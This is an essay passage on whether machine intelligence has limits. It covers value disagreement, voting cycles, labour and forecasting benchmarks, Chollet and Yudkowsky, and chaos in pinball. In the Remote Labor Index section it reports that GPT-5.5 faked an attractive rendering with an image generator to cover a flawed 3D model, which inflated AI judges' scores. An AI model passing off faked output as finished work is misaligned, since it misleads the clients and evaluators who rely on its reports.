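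Petersen also allows that a simple goal might need no learning, so the argument would not apply if someone could specify a paperclip precisely, down to the alloy and the dimensions. He puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30%. That estimate concerns their goals and implies no limit on their intelligence.

### The same machine with a different owner

One way to separate limits on intelligence from limits on its use is to imagine that a machine changes owners overnight and is tested again on the same goals in the same environments. Its scores would stay the same, even if the gap between what the owner wants and what the system pursues changed. Stockfish would play just as well for an owner who had never heard of its programmers. A system whose previous owner only wanted restaurant bills added up could design a protein the next morning, if it could have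 done so the day before. Derived intelligence, wasted capability and inexact goals therefore affect who gets the credit and who benefits, but not how intelligent the machine is.

Jebari and Lundborg's argument is different because it describes a limit on the machine itself. AlphaZero would not become interested in paperclips if it had a new owner. But this limit applies to a specialised machine, and a developer can remove it by retraining the machine.

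Users' goals can limit a machine's intelligence while it is being developed, because developers choose the tasks they train it on, and customers' wishes influence what developers spend money on. If nobody wanted help with negotiating, a developer might never train a system for it, and the system could well be worse at it as a result. How much this limits the machine depends on how far skills carry over from one task to another, and on whether developers can find a reliable way to score the work they want done.

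## How disagreement over values limits the evaluation of intelligence

A developer who trains a system by scoring its work has to decide what counts as good work. In chess the rules decide this, but people who agree on every fact about a short story or a national budget can still disagree about how good it is. Some philosophers and social scientists think people can disagree in the same way about what counts as intelligent. If they are right, the claim that a machine is more intelligent than people is partly a value judgement, and someone with different values could reject it without making a factual mistake.

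### Words that describe and evaluate at once

Philosophers call a concept *thick* if it both describes and evaluates something. "Cruel" is a standard example. Someone who calls a teacher cruel means that she makes pupils suffer and doesn't mind, and condemns her for it. "Wrong" is thin by comparison, because someone who calls an action wrong condemns it but tells us almost nothing about what kind of action it was.

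Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, argue that "intelligent" is thick too, like "healthy". Which behaviour counts as intelligent is partly a factual matter, but calling it intelligent also involves judging that it is desirable. They apply this to AGI roughly as follows:

1. Intelligence is a thick concept.
2. Anyone who defines or measures a thick concept has to decide where its boundaries lie, and those decisions depend on values.
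3. AGI inherits this feature from intelligence. It also raises the question of which machines are worth building, which depends on values as well.
4. Therefore, how to define and measure AGI is a political and social question and not only a technical one.

Existing definitions of AGI and human-level AI support step 2. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most "economically valuable work", which excludes caring for one's own elderly parents. Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar proposed testing whether a machine can turn $100,000 into $1,000,000 within several months. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak suggested testing whether a machine can walk into an average American home and make coffee. A machine could pass either of these two tests and fail the other, and no further measurement would show which is the right test of intelligence.

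Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object to presenting these choices as purely technical, because a definition influences what developers build, and a few large companies currently have most of the say. They do not regard the choices themselves as errors.

"Intelligent" may not express a value judgement in the same way as "cruel". People can call a burglar intelligent without approving of burglary, because they are judging how well the burglar chose the means to a goal. Calling someone intelligent may therefore often be closer to calling a knife sharp. The values that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe enter mostly at an earlier stage, when someone decides which goals to include and how to score success at each one. That is enough to support their conclusion, but it leaves open whether there is a fact about how well a system does once those decisions are made.

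Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, treats intelligence as a "thick evaluation" of a system's behaviour in context, meaning a judgement about how it handles particular situations. Most definitions, including Legg and Hutter's, instead treat intelligence as an ability that the system has regardless of context. Klotz also thinks that the usual criteria of success are circular. People measure species by technology and control of the environment, which are products of general intelligence, and then conclude that general intelligence is the key to success. A species that valued persistence would rank species differently, since horseshoe crabs have survived for more than 450 million years, about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*.

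This is a good reason to doubt that intelligence is the best survival strategy. It is a weaker reason to doubt comparisons of intelligence, because Klotz also writes that humans are by any reasonable measure the most generally intelligent species on Earth. Horseshoe crabs rank above humans when success is measured by persistence, but nobody concludes that they are more intelligent, so intelligence and success must be at least partly separate.

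### What a fool would do

A study of the Kpelle, a people in Liberia who mostly farmed rice, offers vivid evidence of disagreement about intelligence. *You Can't Take It with You* (Greenfield, 1997) describes the study, which was run by a team that included the psychologists Michael Cole and Joseph Glick. The researchers gave participants twenty objects to sort, five each of foods, tools, food containers and items of clothing. They expected participants to sort them into these four categories.

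The participants kept pairing objects by use instead, such as a potato with a knife because the knife cuts the potato. They often said that a wise man could only do it this way. Eventually the exasperated researchers asked how a fool would do it, and the participants sorted the objects into four groups of five.

Greenfield concludes that an ability test assumes its designers and the people taking it agree on which answers are good. Using familiar materials does not remove this problem, since everyone in the study knew what a potato was for, yet the participants considered foolish the answer that the testers considered clever. Cultures also differ in what they call intelligence. Parents in one Kenyan study defined it as the ability to do what needed doing around the homestead without being asked. Cole later argued in *The Illusion of Culture-free Intelligence Testing* that culture-free intelligence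 is "a contradiction in terms".

The fool question was improvised, and the passage that Greenfield quotes from Glick does not give the number of people who answered it. But other evidence makes it hard to believe that the Kpelle lacked the concepts. Cole and Scribner (1974) describe preliminary work, done before related memory experiments, which established that participants knew the items and the linguistic categories they belonged to. *The Cultural Context of Learning and Thinking* (Cole, Gay and colleagues, 1971) reports that the Kpelle also distinguished more than twenty varieties of rice and classified them by colour, yield, grain size, germination time and whether they grew on high ground or in swamps.

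The study supports two conclusions, though people usually mention only the first: there was no agreement about which way of sorting was intelligent, and the participants could sort by category all along. If intelligence were simply "what the tests test", as the psychologist Edwin Boring put it in 1923, asking a different question would have made the participants more intelligent within minutes. It is much more plausible that the first question failed to bring out an ability they already had.

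Greenfield found something similar in Senegal when she poured water from a short, wide beaker into a tall, thin one and asked unschooled Wolof children whether the amount had changed. The children were silent when she asked why they thought or said it was the same, but when she asked why the water *was* the same, they gave reasons as articulate as those of the children in Geneva on whom the psychologist Jean Piaget had based the test.

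These cases count against Klotz's refusal to treat intelligence as an ability that a system keeps from one situation to the next. Even if a new question creates a new situation, as Klotz could reply, something about the participants has to explain why they did well in it, and "ability" is the ordinary word for that.

The Kpelle participants also correctly applied a standard they thought foolish. Some philosophers doubt that anyone can separate the descriptive part of a thick concept from its evaluative part, because an outsider who didn't share the evaluation would not know how to apply the word to new cases. The Kpelle participants had no such difficulty, at least when sorting objects.

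### A hundred judges

Evaluators find it harder to reach a shared verdict when they want different things, even if they understand one another perfectly. Suppose a hundred judges compare short stories in pairs. Sixty prefer plain prose and forty prefer ornate prose. Each judge chooses the story in their preferred style and considers how well written the stories are only if both are in the same style.

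A machine's plain story beats a mediocre ornate one by 60 votes to 40. Its developer then releases a far better version, which writes a far better plain story but wins by the same margin, because no plain story can get more than 60 votes against an ornate rival. The vote no longer measures improvement in the machine.

The improvement would show up in a contest against another plain story. The two stories would not differ in style, so all hundred judges would vote for the better written one. The limit of 60 therefore depends on the jury and the rival story.

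It also depends on how firmly the judges hold their preferences. Suppose instead that the forty lovers of ornate prose mark each story out of ten for craft and deduct four marks if it is plain. If the machine's plain story earns 9 for craft, they give it 5. That still beats an ornate story with a mark of 4, so the machine gets all hundred votes. But even a perfect plain story gets only 6 from the forty, so they will still prefer any ornate story with a mark above 6. Better work can therefore overcome disagreement over values only up to a point.

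A system that can answer each judge separately avoids the limit. If sixty judges prefer plain stories and forty prefer ornate ones, it can write a plain story for the sixty and an ornate one for the forty, and it wins every vote if both are good enough. Chatbots already work like this to some extent, since two people who ask for a bedtime story can get different ones.

Some tasks require one answer for everyone. If sixty citizens want to join a war and forty want to stay out, the country has to do one or the other. A government can sometimes avoid this by letting each region decide, as with rules about Sunday shopping. It can't do that with a war, however intelligent its adviser is, though the adviser might find a third option that both sides prefer, such as a way to end the threat that made the sixty want to fight.

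### When there is no best ruler

Three groups can create a worse problem than a limit on votes. Suppose the hundred judges have to choose a ruler from three candidates, Ames, Brandt and Costa, and each group ranks them clearly.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 judges | Ames | Brandt | Costa |
| 35 judges | Brandt | Costa | Ames |
| 25 judges | Costa | Ames | Brandt |

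Ames beats Brandt by 65 votes to 35, because the first and last groups in the table both prefer Ames. Brandt beats Costa by 75 to 25, yet Costa beats Ames by 60 to 40. The majority's preferences form a cycle, a possibility that the French mathematician Condorcet described in the eighteenth century. Whoever takes power, at least 60 of the 100 judges would have preferred the same rival.

Each judge in this example could always rank the candidates consistently. The circular ranking appears only when someone tries to combine the judges' rankings into one.

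Choosing a voting rule produces a winner but doesn't remove the difficulty:

- If the candidate with the most first choices wins, it is Ames, with 40.
- If a first choice earns two points and a second choice one, it is Brandt, with 110 points against 105 for Ames and 85 for Costa.
- If Ames and Brandt face each other first and the winner meets Costa, it is Costa. In this kind of knockout, whichever candidate sits out the first round wins.

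The judges would have to agree on a rule for combining their judgments before they could agree on a measure of intelligence, and each group has an obvious reason to prefer the rule that suits it. Arrow's theorem shows that this difficulty is general. The theorem also creates a problem for comparing agents by treating each environment's ranking of them as a vote.

A superintelligence might be able to carry out any of the three candidates' programmes flawlessly, predict every consequence, and know every judge's ranking. It still could not say which programme is best by majority preference, because for each programme there is another that a majority prefers. More intelligence would not help, just as it would not help someone name the largest whole number. A critic would therefore be right that "the best possible ruler" can be an empty description, but it does not follow that "a better ruler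 than any we have had" is empty. If the superintelligence found a fourth programme that all three groups ranked first, that programme would win under each of the rules above.

### Proving a theorem, writing a novel and governing a country

The natural reply to the argument from values is that each judge's standard still separates better from worse, as with the decathlon's scoring tables. Disagreement can keep judges from agreeing on a verdict, but it doesn't change what the system can do. This reply works better for some tasks than for others.

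Disagreement over values limits the evaluation of intelligence least when the task is proving a theorem. Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* reports that in November 2026 a thousand AI agents took 30 hours to convert an existing proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. A proof-checking program gives the same result whatever the person running it thinks of number theory, though people still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended. Mathematicians' values can lead them to disagree about whether a theorem was worth proving or whether a proof explains anything, but those values don't affect whether the proof is valid. Someone who finds number theory dull can still recognise that one system proves more of it than another.

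Novels are harder to evaluate because readers judge them by many standards, which are seldom written down. A machine could still be better than human novelists. It could write so well in every style that readers who love plain prose and readers who love ornate prose would each prefer its books to any others in the style they like. These readers would still disagree about which of its novels was the best.

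A more awkward problem is that a reader's standard may change. Herman Melville's *Moby-Dick* sold poorly in his lifetime and became a classic decades after his death. An original novel can teach its readers what to look for, so it may rank differently by the standards it helps to create than by those in place when it appears. The reply still holds, because the book has a definite rank by either standard. But an evaluator in the first year can apply only the earlier standard, and might give a low rank to what later readers would consider a machine's best work.

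Governing a country is the hardest of the three, since many of its decisions bind everyone and nobody can run the same country twice to compare the results. Still, a government can improve even when people disagree about values. Suppose two factions score governments from 0 to 1, and the present one gets 0.4 from both because it wastes money that each would have spent on something. A machine whose policies scored 0.7 with the first faction and 0.6 with the second would govern better by both standards. Once the waste is gone, the remaining choice might be between policies that score 0.9 with the first faction and 0.5 with the second, and policies that score 0.6 with the first and 0.8 with the second. Disagreement matters at that point because neither option is better by both standards.

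Some citizens also care who governs, not only how well they do it. A person who believes that a legitimate ruler must be a human being whom the voters can remove will give a machine a low score whatever it achieves. That belief may be an excellent reason not to put a machine in charge, but the score does not measure how well the machine understands economics, and more intelligence would not raise it.

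Training is an exception, as it was for users' goals. If a developer combines the hundred judges' votes into one reward and lets the model submit only one story at a time, the developer will mostly reward plain prose, and the model may never learn to write ornate prose well. A developer who recorded which judge preferred which story could train the same model to write both styles.

### How evaluators score work that nobody can check automatically

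People who test AI systems on work that needs judgement usually pick one standard and apply it throughout. The Remote Labor Index does this for freelance work. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI jointly introduced it in October 2025 (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, *Remote Labor Index*, 2025). It gives AI agents 240 projects, worth $144,000 in total, that clients had paid freelancers to do (The Decoder, *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*). The projects include architecture, graphic design, animation, audio, data analysis and web applications. In one, the agent receives a scanned property plan, photographs and measurements, and has to produce a floor plan, furniture layouts and realistic pictures of the bathroom.

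Human evaluators compare each result with a paid professional's work and judge whether a client would accept it. This question is narrower than what good design is. The score is the share of projects on which evaluators rate the agent's work at least as good as the professional's. Because every system is compared with the same professional's work and receives a percentage, the scores can always be put in order, which prevents circles like the one with the three rulers. However, the index relies on the client's values, much as OpenAI's charter relies on the market's, so an architect who despised what clients like would learn little from it about good architecture.

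The best agent managed 2.5% of the projects when the index appeared. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1% by July 2026, and in November Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported 41.3% for the new model and 21.3% for the next best in the table. The top score rose more than sixteenfold in about thirteen months, on tasks where no program can look up the right answer. Evaluators could see these large improvements despite any disagreement about good design.

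A score of 100% may be out of reach for reasons other than ability. The same evaluator would probably not find that two equally skilled designers match each other on every project, because tastes differ and each project gets only one submission. The index doesn't show how much of the remaining 58.7% comes from such differences and how much from bad work. The examples in The Decoder suggest that bad work was still a large part in July. On one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a building while its 3D model was flawed.

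The researchers also tried using AI models as judges. These ranked the systems in the right order but gave GPT-5.5 a score almost three times too high, and Claude Opus 4.8 one about two and a half times too high. The Center for AI Safety attributes this to the judges' difficulty in using professional software, since catching the fake picture meant opening the 3D model and inspecting it. This was a failure to check the work properly, and agreement about values would not have fixed it. (Evaluators who cannot follow an answer at all raise a separate problem.)

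Work that is hard to check is different from work whose value people dispute, though the two are easily confused. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between AI systems' performance on tasks with easily verified results and on open-ended ones. They point out that most existing tests of whether AI can automate AI research use tasks whose success is easy to verify, and that AI has improved rapidly at those. When they had leading agents attempt open-ended research and write papers about it, expert reviewers rejected the papers "unambiguously".

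The reviewers' agreement suggests that conflicting values had little to do with the result. If the reviewers had been like the hundred judges, some of them would presumably have liked the papers. The gap in this case therefore looks like a real difference in capability. One plausible explanation is that developers can train a system far more cheaply when a program can score each attempt than when an expert has to read it.

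An employer's standard can be just as clear. Epoch tried six models on real tasks from its own work, including the two at the top of its own index of AI capabilities. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of employees. The models might have met another employer's standard, but Epoch could tell that they fell short of its own without first settling what intelligence is.

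## Whether capability has an upper limit

A model that falls short of an employer's standard may meet it a year later, but some tasks have an *upper limit*, a level of performance that no agent can exceed. Critics of superintelligence sometimes argue that such limits exist and that people are already close to them. There is good evidence that limits exist, but the evidence that people are close to them is much weaker and varies widely by task.

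### Noughts and crosses, chess and the real world

*Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) approaches the question through games. In noughts and crosses, each of the nine squares is empty or holds a nought or a cross, so there are at most 3⁹ = 19,683 positions. A computer can work backwards from the finished games to find a best move in each position, and a player who always makes such a move never loses. If the world consisted only of noughts and crosses, nobody could behave more intelligently than this player, and faster computers would only make the same moves sooner.

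Chess has a best strategy too, and the method for finding it is the same. A position is winning for the player to move if at least one move leads to a losing position for the opponent. It is losing if every move leads to a winning position for the opponent, and otherwise it is a draw. But there are far too many positions for any existing computer to work through, so chess programs can keep getting closer to perfect play without reaching it. Hutter thinks the universe might contain enough matter to build a perfect chess player, though probably not a perfect Go player, and it is easy to invent a game too big for a computer made of all the matter within reach.

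Even in these games, the limit depends on the goal. Two players who never lose at noughts and crosses have both reached the limit for not losing, but one may beat children more often by setting better traps. Beating weak opponents has a different limit because the best way to do it depends on each opponent's habits.

For the real world, Hutter uses universal intelligence, a measure on which the ideal agent AIXI scores highest, though no computer can run it. Real systems can also approach this maximum but never reach it. Genewein and colleagues, who include Hutter, add that brute-force approximations of AIXI would need very rapidly growing amounts of computing power for steady gains in intelligence. In practice, progress by that route would stall long before getting near the maximum.

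### How a bounded score becomes infinite

Hutter shows that whether a maximum intelligence rules out an intelligence explosion depends partly on how one measures intelligence. Suppose a perfect chess program has intelligence *I* = 1, and at each time *t* before 1 the best existing program has intelligence *t*. Progress is steady and ends at 1. If one measures the same programs by 1/(1 − *I*) instead, their intelligence grows without limit as *t* approaches 1.

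| *I* | 1/(1 − *I*) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 |

As *t* approaches 1, the new score goes to infinity in a finite time, which is a mathematical singularity, but every program makes the same moves as before. Both scales rank the programs in the same order and differ only in the size of the gaps between programs.

Chess players use both bounded and unbounded scales. A player's expected share of the points against a particular opponent, *E*, cannot exceed 1. The corresponding lead in Elo rating, 400 × log₁₀(*E*/(1 − *E*)), has no theoretical maximum. A lead of 400 points means an expected share of 0.909, 800 means 0.990, and 1,200 means 0.999. The last 400 points add less than 0.01 to the share, so steady progress in Elo rating can look like stagnation when measured by expected share.

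"Unlimited intelligence" therefore has no definite meaning until someone chooses a scale. But the best possible way of playing, if there is one, is the same on every scale that keeps the ranking.

Hutter finds the original scale more natural for chess, because a program at *t* + 0.001 is only slightly better than one at *t*. But he suggests that in a society of agents close to AIXI, a tiny lead could decide which agent survives or holds power. He compares this to a race decided by a split second, though he calls the analogy weak.

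A test made of short tasks can make people look much closer to the limit of capability than they are on long tasks. Suppose a job has 1,000 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A worker who gets each step right 99% of the time will finish about one job in 23,000, since 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.00004. A worker who gets each step right 99.9% of the time will finish more than a third of such jobs, since 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.37. On any single step, both workers are close to the limit and hard to tell apart. Real workers can often correct their mistakes, which narrows the gap without necessarily closing it.

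### Chollet's argument from the environment

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the programming library Keras, located the limit outside the brain. His 2017 essay on the impossibility of an intelligence explosion argued roughly as follows:

1. A brain works only as part of a larger system that includes a body, an upbringing, a culture and its tools.
2. That system limits what the brain can do. A clever person who grows up in the jungle does not become a physicist, and children raised without human culture never fully acquire language.
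3. If the brain were the main limit, people with exceptional IQs would have exceptional power over the world, and they do not.
4. Therefore a better brain, natural or artificial, would achieve little more in the same surroundings.

Chollet added that systems which improve themselves soon run into bottlenecks elsewhere. His main example is science, where each generation has better tools than the last, yet he thinks progress has been roughly linear.

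Yudkowsky responded in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where he works on the risks of advanced AI. His main objection is that Chollet's argument would also prove that people cannot be much more capable than chimpanzees. Chimpanzees also depend on their surroundings, and even the cleverest have never built a rocket, but it would have been wrong to infer that no primate could reach the Moon.

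He rejects step 3 because human brains are so similar. Einstein's brain was not a hundred times larger than other people's, or ten thousand times faster, so we can infer little about what such a brain could do from the modest differences in what people achieve. He also doesn't think that a civilisation must outperform any single mind. In a game called Kasparov versus the World, Garry Kasparov beat thousands of players who coordinated their moves online under the guidance of four chess masters.

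Yudkowsky's best example is AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself for three days and surpassed everything people knew about the game. No human could have reinvented Go strategy alone and then beaten the masters, so the limits of individual people were a poor guide to the limits of a machine.

The comparison with chimpanzees refutes any general rule that surroundings keep a better brain from achieving much more, but it does not show that there is a second gap of the same size above us. AlphaGo Zero is also an unusually favourable case, because the rules of Go are the program's entire environment and a computer can simulate them perfectly. The program could therefore get as much experience as it needed from simulated games. Nobody has a perfect simulator of a disease or an economy, so Chollet's bottlenecks are real in those areas.

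Yudkowsky accepts that limits imposed by an AI's surroundings would matter. If AI researchers thought a thousand times faster but could do no new physics or biology experiments, he guesses that progress in AI might speed up only fiftyfold. That would be 95% less than the full speedup, but it would still compress fifty years of research into one. He uses the phrase "bounded, therefore harmless" for the mistake of assuming that something with limits can't be dangerous.

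### Intelligence as a conversion ratio

Chollet later made a different argument in a post that Towell quotes and criticises in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*. Chollet wrote that intelligence is "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". The ratio describes how efficiently a learner turns experience into the ability to handle new situations, so a more intelligent learner needs less experience to reach the same ability. On this view, raising intelligence is more like making a ball rounder than making a tower taller, because further polishing makes little difference once the ball is nearly round. Towell takes Chollet to mean that human intelligence is already near this bound, and that people can get most of a machine's other advantages, such as speed and perfect recall, by using computers and notebooks.

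The ratio probably has a maximum, since no learner can work out what its evidence leaves open. AIXI's method of learning gives a precise version of this bound. Genewein and colleagues note that this method makes the fewest prediction mistakes, averaged over all computable environments.

But a limit on efficiency does not limit total output. An engine that runs between 500 and 300 kelvin, for example, can turn at most 1 − 300/500, or 40%, of the heat supplied to it into work. A model steam engine and a ship's engine might both come near this limit, at 38%, but the ship's engine would do far more work because it takes in far more heat. Similarly, a machine could learn no more efficiently than a person and still become far more capable by learning from a thousand times as much experience.

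Towell doubts that notebooks make up for the limits of human working memory. A notebook can hold 500 variables, but its owner can think about only seven or so at a time and will miss a pattern that involves all 500. His example is AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which succeeded after people had worked on the problem for decades with supercomputers. People made AlphaFold, so Chollet could answer that it is one of their tools. But if the tools include AI systems that do most of the work, the claim that "people with tools" are near the limit is no longer a claim about human intelligence.

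The evidence that human learning is near its own bound is also weak. Towell mentions that people score about 85% on ARC, a set of puzzles that Chollet designed to test learning from a few examples. This shows that people are good at such puzzles, but showing that they are near the optimum would require working out how few examples an ideal learner would need.

### Limits that apply to any machine

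Genewein and colleagues list six sources of limits on any superintelligence: physics, real time, the manipulation of matter, ignorance, computational complexity and logic.

One physical limit on computing is the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information, which is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature. A brain uses about 20 watts, enough for roughly 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second. Hutter cites estimates that the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations a second. Even if each operation erased a hundred bits, the same power could support thousands of times as much calculation. This rough comparison measures computation rather than intelligence, but nothing in it suggests that the brain is close to the physical limit.

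Logic sets limits that no amount of computing can overcome. No program can determine, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. A superintelligence could not do this either, though it might well settle many individual cases that people have failed to settle.

Computational complexity limits which problems a computer can solve in a reasonable time, even when it could solve them in principle. These limits usually describe the worst cases, and Genewein and colleagues point out that approximate solutions often work well long before the worst case matters. For example, a delivery company can save plenty of fuel without finding the shortest possible route. Some of the limits are also only conjectures. The Exponential Time Hypothesis holds, roughly, that the time needed to solve the hardest logic puzzles of a certain type grows exponentially with the number of variables. Genewein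 and colleagues list candidate refutations of this hypothesis among the recent achievements of AI systems, so a more capable machine might show that a supposed limit does not exist.

Physical processes take time, which limits how fast a machine can get results in the physical world. Pinker's point that science has to wait for experiments applies except where a simulation is accurate enough to replace them. Factories take time and energy to build, and some logically possible arrangements of matter can't be made in a finite space with finite energy.

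Despite these limits, Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, at least if you count large groups of AI systems working together. They expect the cost of computing power and diminishing returns to research to set the upper limit.

Critics of superintelligence most often argue that ignorance limits capability, because measurements always have finite precision and in some systems a tiny error soon ruins a prediction.

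### Twelve bounces of a pinball

Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, written for the research group AI Impacts, describe two kinds of task at which a machine might have little room to outperform people. Some are so easy that people already do them almost perfectly, like noughts and crosses, and others are so hard that neither people nor machines can do them well. Heninger and Johnson count many predictions about *chaotic* systems, in which small uncertainties grow exponentially, as too hard. Weather simulations, for example, are useful for about ten days, after which they do worse than a guess based on the historical averages for the place.

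Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, works out a simpler case, in which a ball bounces between three discs on a flat, frictionless table. Each disc has radius *R* = 2 centimetres, and the discs are at least *L* = 5 centimetres apart.

- The ball approaches a disc along a line that passes a distance *b* to the side of the disc's centre. It strikes the disc at an angle θ, where *b* = *R* sin θ.
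- A second ball on a parallel line a tiny distance d*b* away strikes at an angle that differs by dθ = d*b*/(*R* cos θ).
- Each ball leaves at the same angle at which it arrived, so the two paths now diverge by 2dθ. By the next disc they are at least 2*L* dθ apart.
- Since cos θ is never more than 1, the new gap is at least (2*L*/*R*) d*b*, which is 5 d*b*.

Every bounce therefore multiplies the error by at least five. If the initial error is the width of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, then after twelve bounces it is at least 5¹² × 10⁻¹⁰ metres, or 2.4 centimetres. That is more than the radius of a disc, so a ball that should hit the centre may miss the disc. Measuring the position more precisely would not help, because quantum mechanics would then make the velocity less certain.

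By the same formula, better instruments extend predictions only slightly. Someone who can place the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre can predict its path only until the fourth bounce. Placing it with atomic precision, which is a million times finer, extends the prediction only to the twelfth. Heninger and Johnson describe the returns to precision as logarithmic.

Heninger's calculation is sound, but it doesn't support his conclusion that chaos also limits skill. He argues that nobody can plan a consistently good strategy without knowing what will happen. But he also describes how professional players catch the ball with the flippers and aim for ramps that return it to them, which keeps it away from the chaotic part of the table. People can already play for far longer than they can predict the ball's path. A reader's comment on the LessWrong copy of *You can’t predict a game of pinball*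 quotes the writer Gwern as saying that professionals can go for days without losing a ball, until tiredness stops them.

A player can do this by watching the ball and correcting its course before the error grows. Engineers use the same method to hold the extremely unstable plasma inside a fusion reactor. A commenter on *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, the LessWrong copy of the introductory post, points out that the method only works while the controller stays in contact with the system. A machine that had to launch the ball once and could not touch it again would face Heninger's limit in full. Whether chaos limits a task therefore depends on whether the agent can keep intervening.

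### Forecasting world events

Forecasters usually can't make their task easier by controlling the events they have to predict. The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, whose argument AI Impacts summarises, expect the limits on capability to be lowest for long-term goals. Detailed prediction fails for these goals, and the best available methods are rules of thumb that don't require exceptional skill.

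Kapoor and Narayanan have turned a similar idea into a testable prediction. In a passage quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (July 2026), they argue that people are already close to the limit in two areas: forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, and persuading people to act against their own interests. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software, in either area. Their reason is that both have a high "irreducible error", caused by the randomness of the events themselves.

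The usual measure of a forecast, the *Brier score*, makes this idea precise. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If an event really has probability *p* and a forecaster says *q*, the expected score is

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

The first term is the irreducible error, and the second is the error the forecaster adds. For an event with a 30% chance, a perfect forecaster can expect a score of 0.21, and one who says 40% can expect 0.22. Kapoor and Narayanan in effect claim that the second term is already close to zero for the best human forecasters.

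Nobody can check this directly, because we can observe whether an event happened but not what *p* was. The value of *p* also depends on what the forecaster can find out. A coin toss is fifty-fifty for a spectator, but not for a robot that films the coin with a high-speed camera. So a machine with more information may be able to reduce error that no person can.

The best evidence comes from ForecastBench, a running test that compares AI systems with *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the test, reported in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that superforecasters led by 0.017 Brier points. A leading model released in 2024 had scored 0.117, and another improved on that a year later with 0.102. The institute expected AI systems to match superforecasters in November 2026 if progress continued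 at that rate.

By July 2026, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. A system from Cassi AI was the first to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions taken from prediction markets. These questions often concern one-off events, where large amounts of data help less. The institute considered the results better evidence of parity than of AI being ahead.

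Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the answer, disputes that AI systems have reached even parity. *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores come from a single round in 2024, so the AI systems are being compared with people who last took part two years ago. The objection is fair, and the institute acknowledges that its statistical adjustment grows less reliable with time. A superforecaster quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds that if enough systems take the test, one will eventually pass by chance.

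Another difficulty is that a system can score well on market questions by repeating the market's price. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, examined the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by 11 August. After a correction for the number of tests, none had beaten the price it was given, and 442 had done worse. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026) found that the amount of information models add to the price hardly changed as they grew larger over two years, whereas superforecasters added far more in the one human round available.

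Direct contests avoid some of these problems. Astral Codex Ten reports that humans took the first two places in the spring round of the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament with about fifty questions, and an AI system from the company Preseen came third. In a separate tournament on financial questions, Preseen's system beat every human.

So far, these results fit Kapoor and Narayanan's prediction, because no system has clearly outperformed the best people. But they fit the opposite prediction nearly as well, because a system that matches people now could go on to surpass them or level off. Astral Codex Ten, which generally disagrees with Kapoor and Narayanan, considers forecasting a great test case for this reason and expects a decisive answer within two years.

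If forecasting accuracy has a ceiling, a forecaster who reaches it could still achieve more in other ways. One developer told Astral Codex Ten that his system had turned $35 into $2 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months. Astral Codex Ten attributes such profits partly to speed and diligence, since an AI system can bet on hundreds of markets a week while a person is still researching a few. A machine that may only match a person when the goal is accuracy can therefore be far ahead when the goal is to make money from forecasts.

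### Persuading people

The prediction about persuasion has less evidence for or against it. Narayanan explained it in an interview with the digital-rights group EFF, saying he doubted that any "magic piece of text" could persuade people of something they never wanted to believe. Heninger and Johnson offer a possible physical reason. If the brain amplifies tiny uncertainties as a pinball table does, even a superintelligence could not always predict how someone will respond, which would make long-term control over that person harder.

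The pinball players' answer also applies to persuasion. A persuader hears each reply and can adjust the next sentence, so they do not need to predict the whole conversation. Narayanan may be right that no single text works like magic, but months of conversation with an attentive partner might still have a large effect.

A persuader may also be able to choose its targets. Suppose only one person in a thousand would fall for a certain fraud. A swindler who can approach fifty people will probably find no victims, while a machine that can approach a million will find about a thousand. Even if Kapoor and Narayanan are right about persuasion, and the machine is on average no more skilled than the swindler, it could still do far more damage.

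The claim that people are near the limit of persuasion is also harder to test than the one about forecasting. It concerns getting people to act against their own interests, and researchers cannot ethically make a serious attempt at that. Changing someone's answer to a survey question is a much smaller achievement. For now, the claim is a plausible guess, without anything like the record of scores that exists for forecasting.

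### How far below the limit people are

A limit supports the critics only if people are close to it. A task can have a maximum score of 100 whether people score 98 or 3. Hutter sees no good argument that people are near the top of even the biological scale, though he admits he cannot rule out that we are "already near-optimal goal achievers". His extrapolation from worms to dogs to people makes more capable minds plausible but doesn't show how far people are from the limit.

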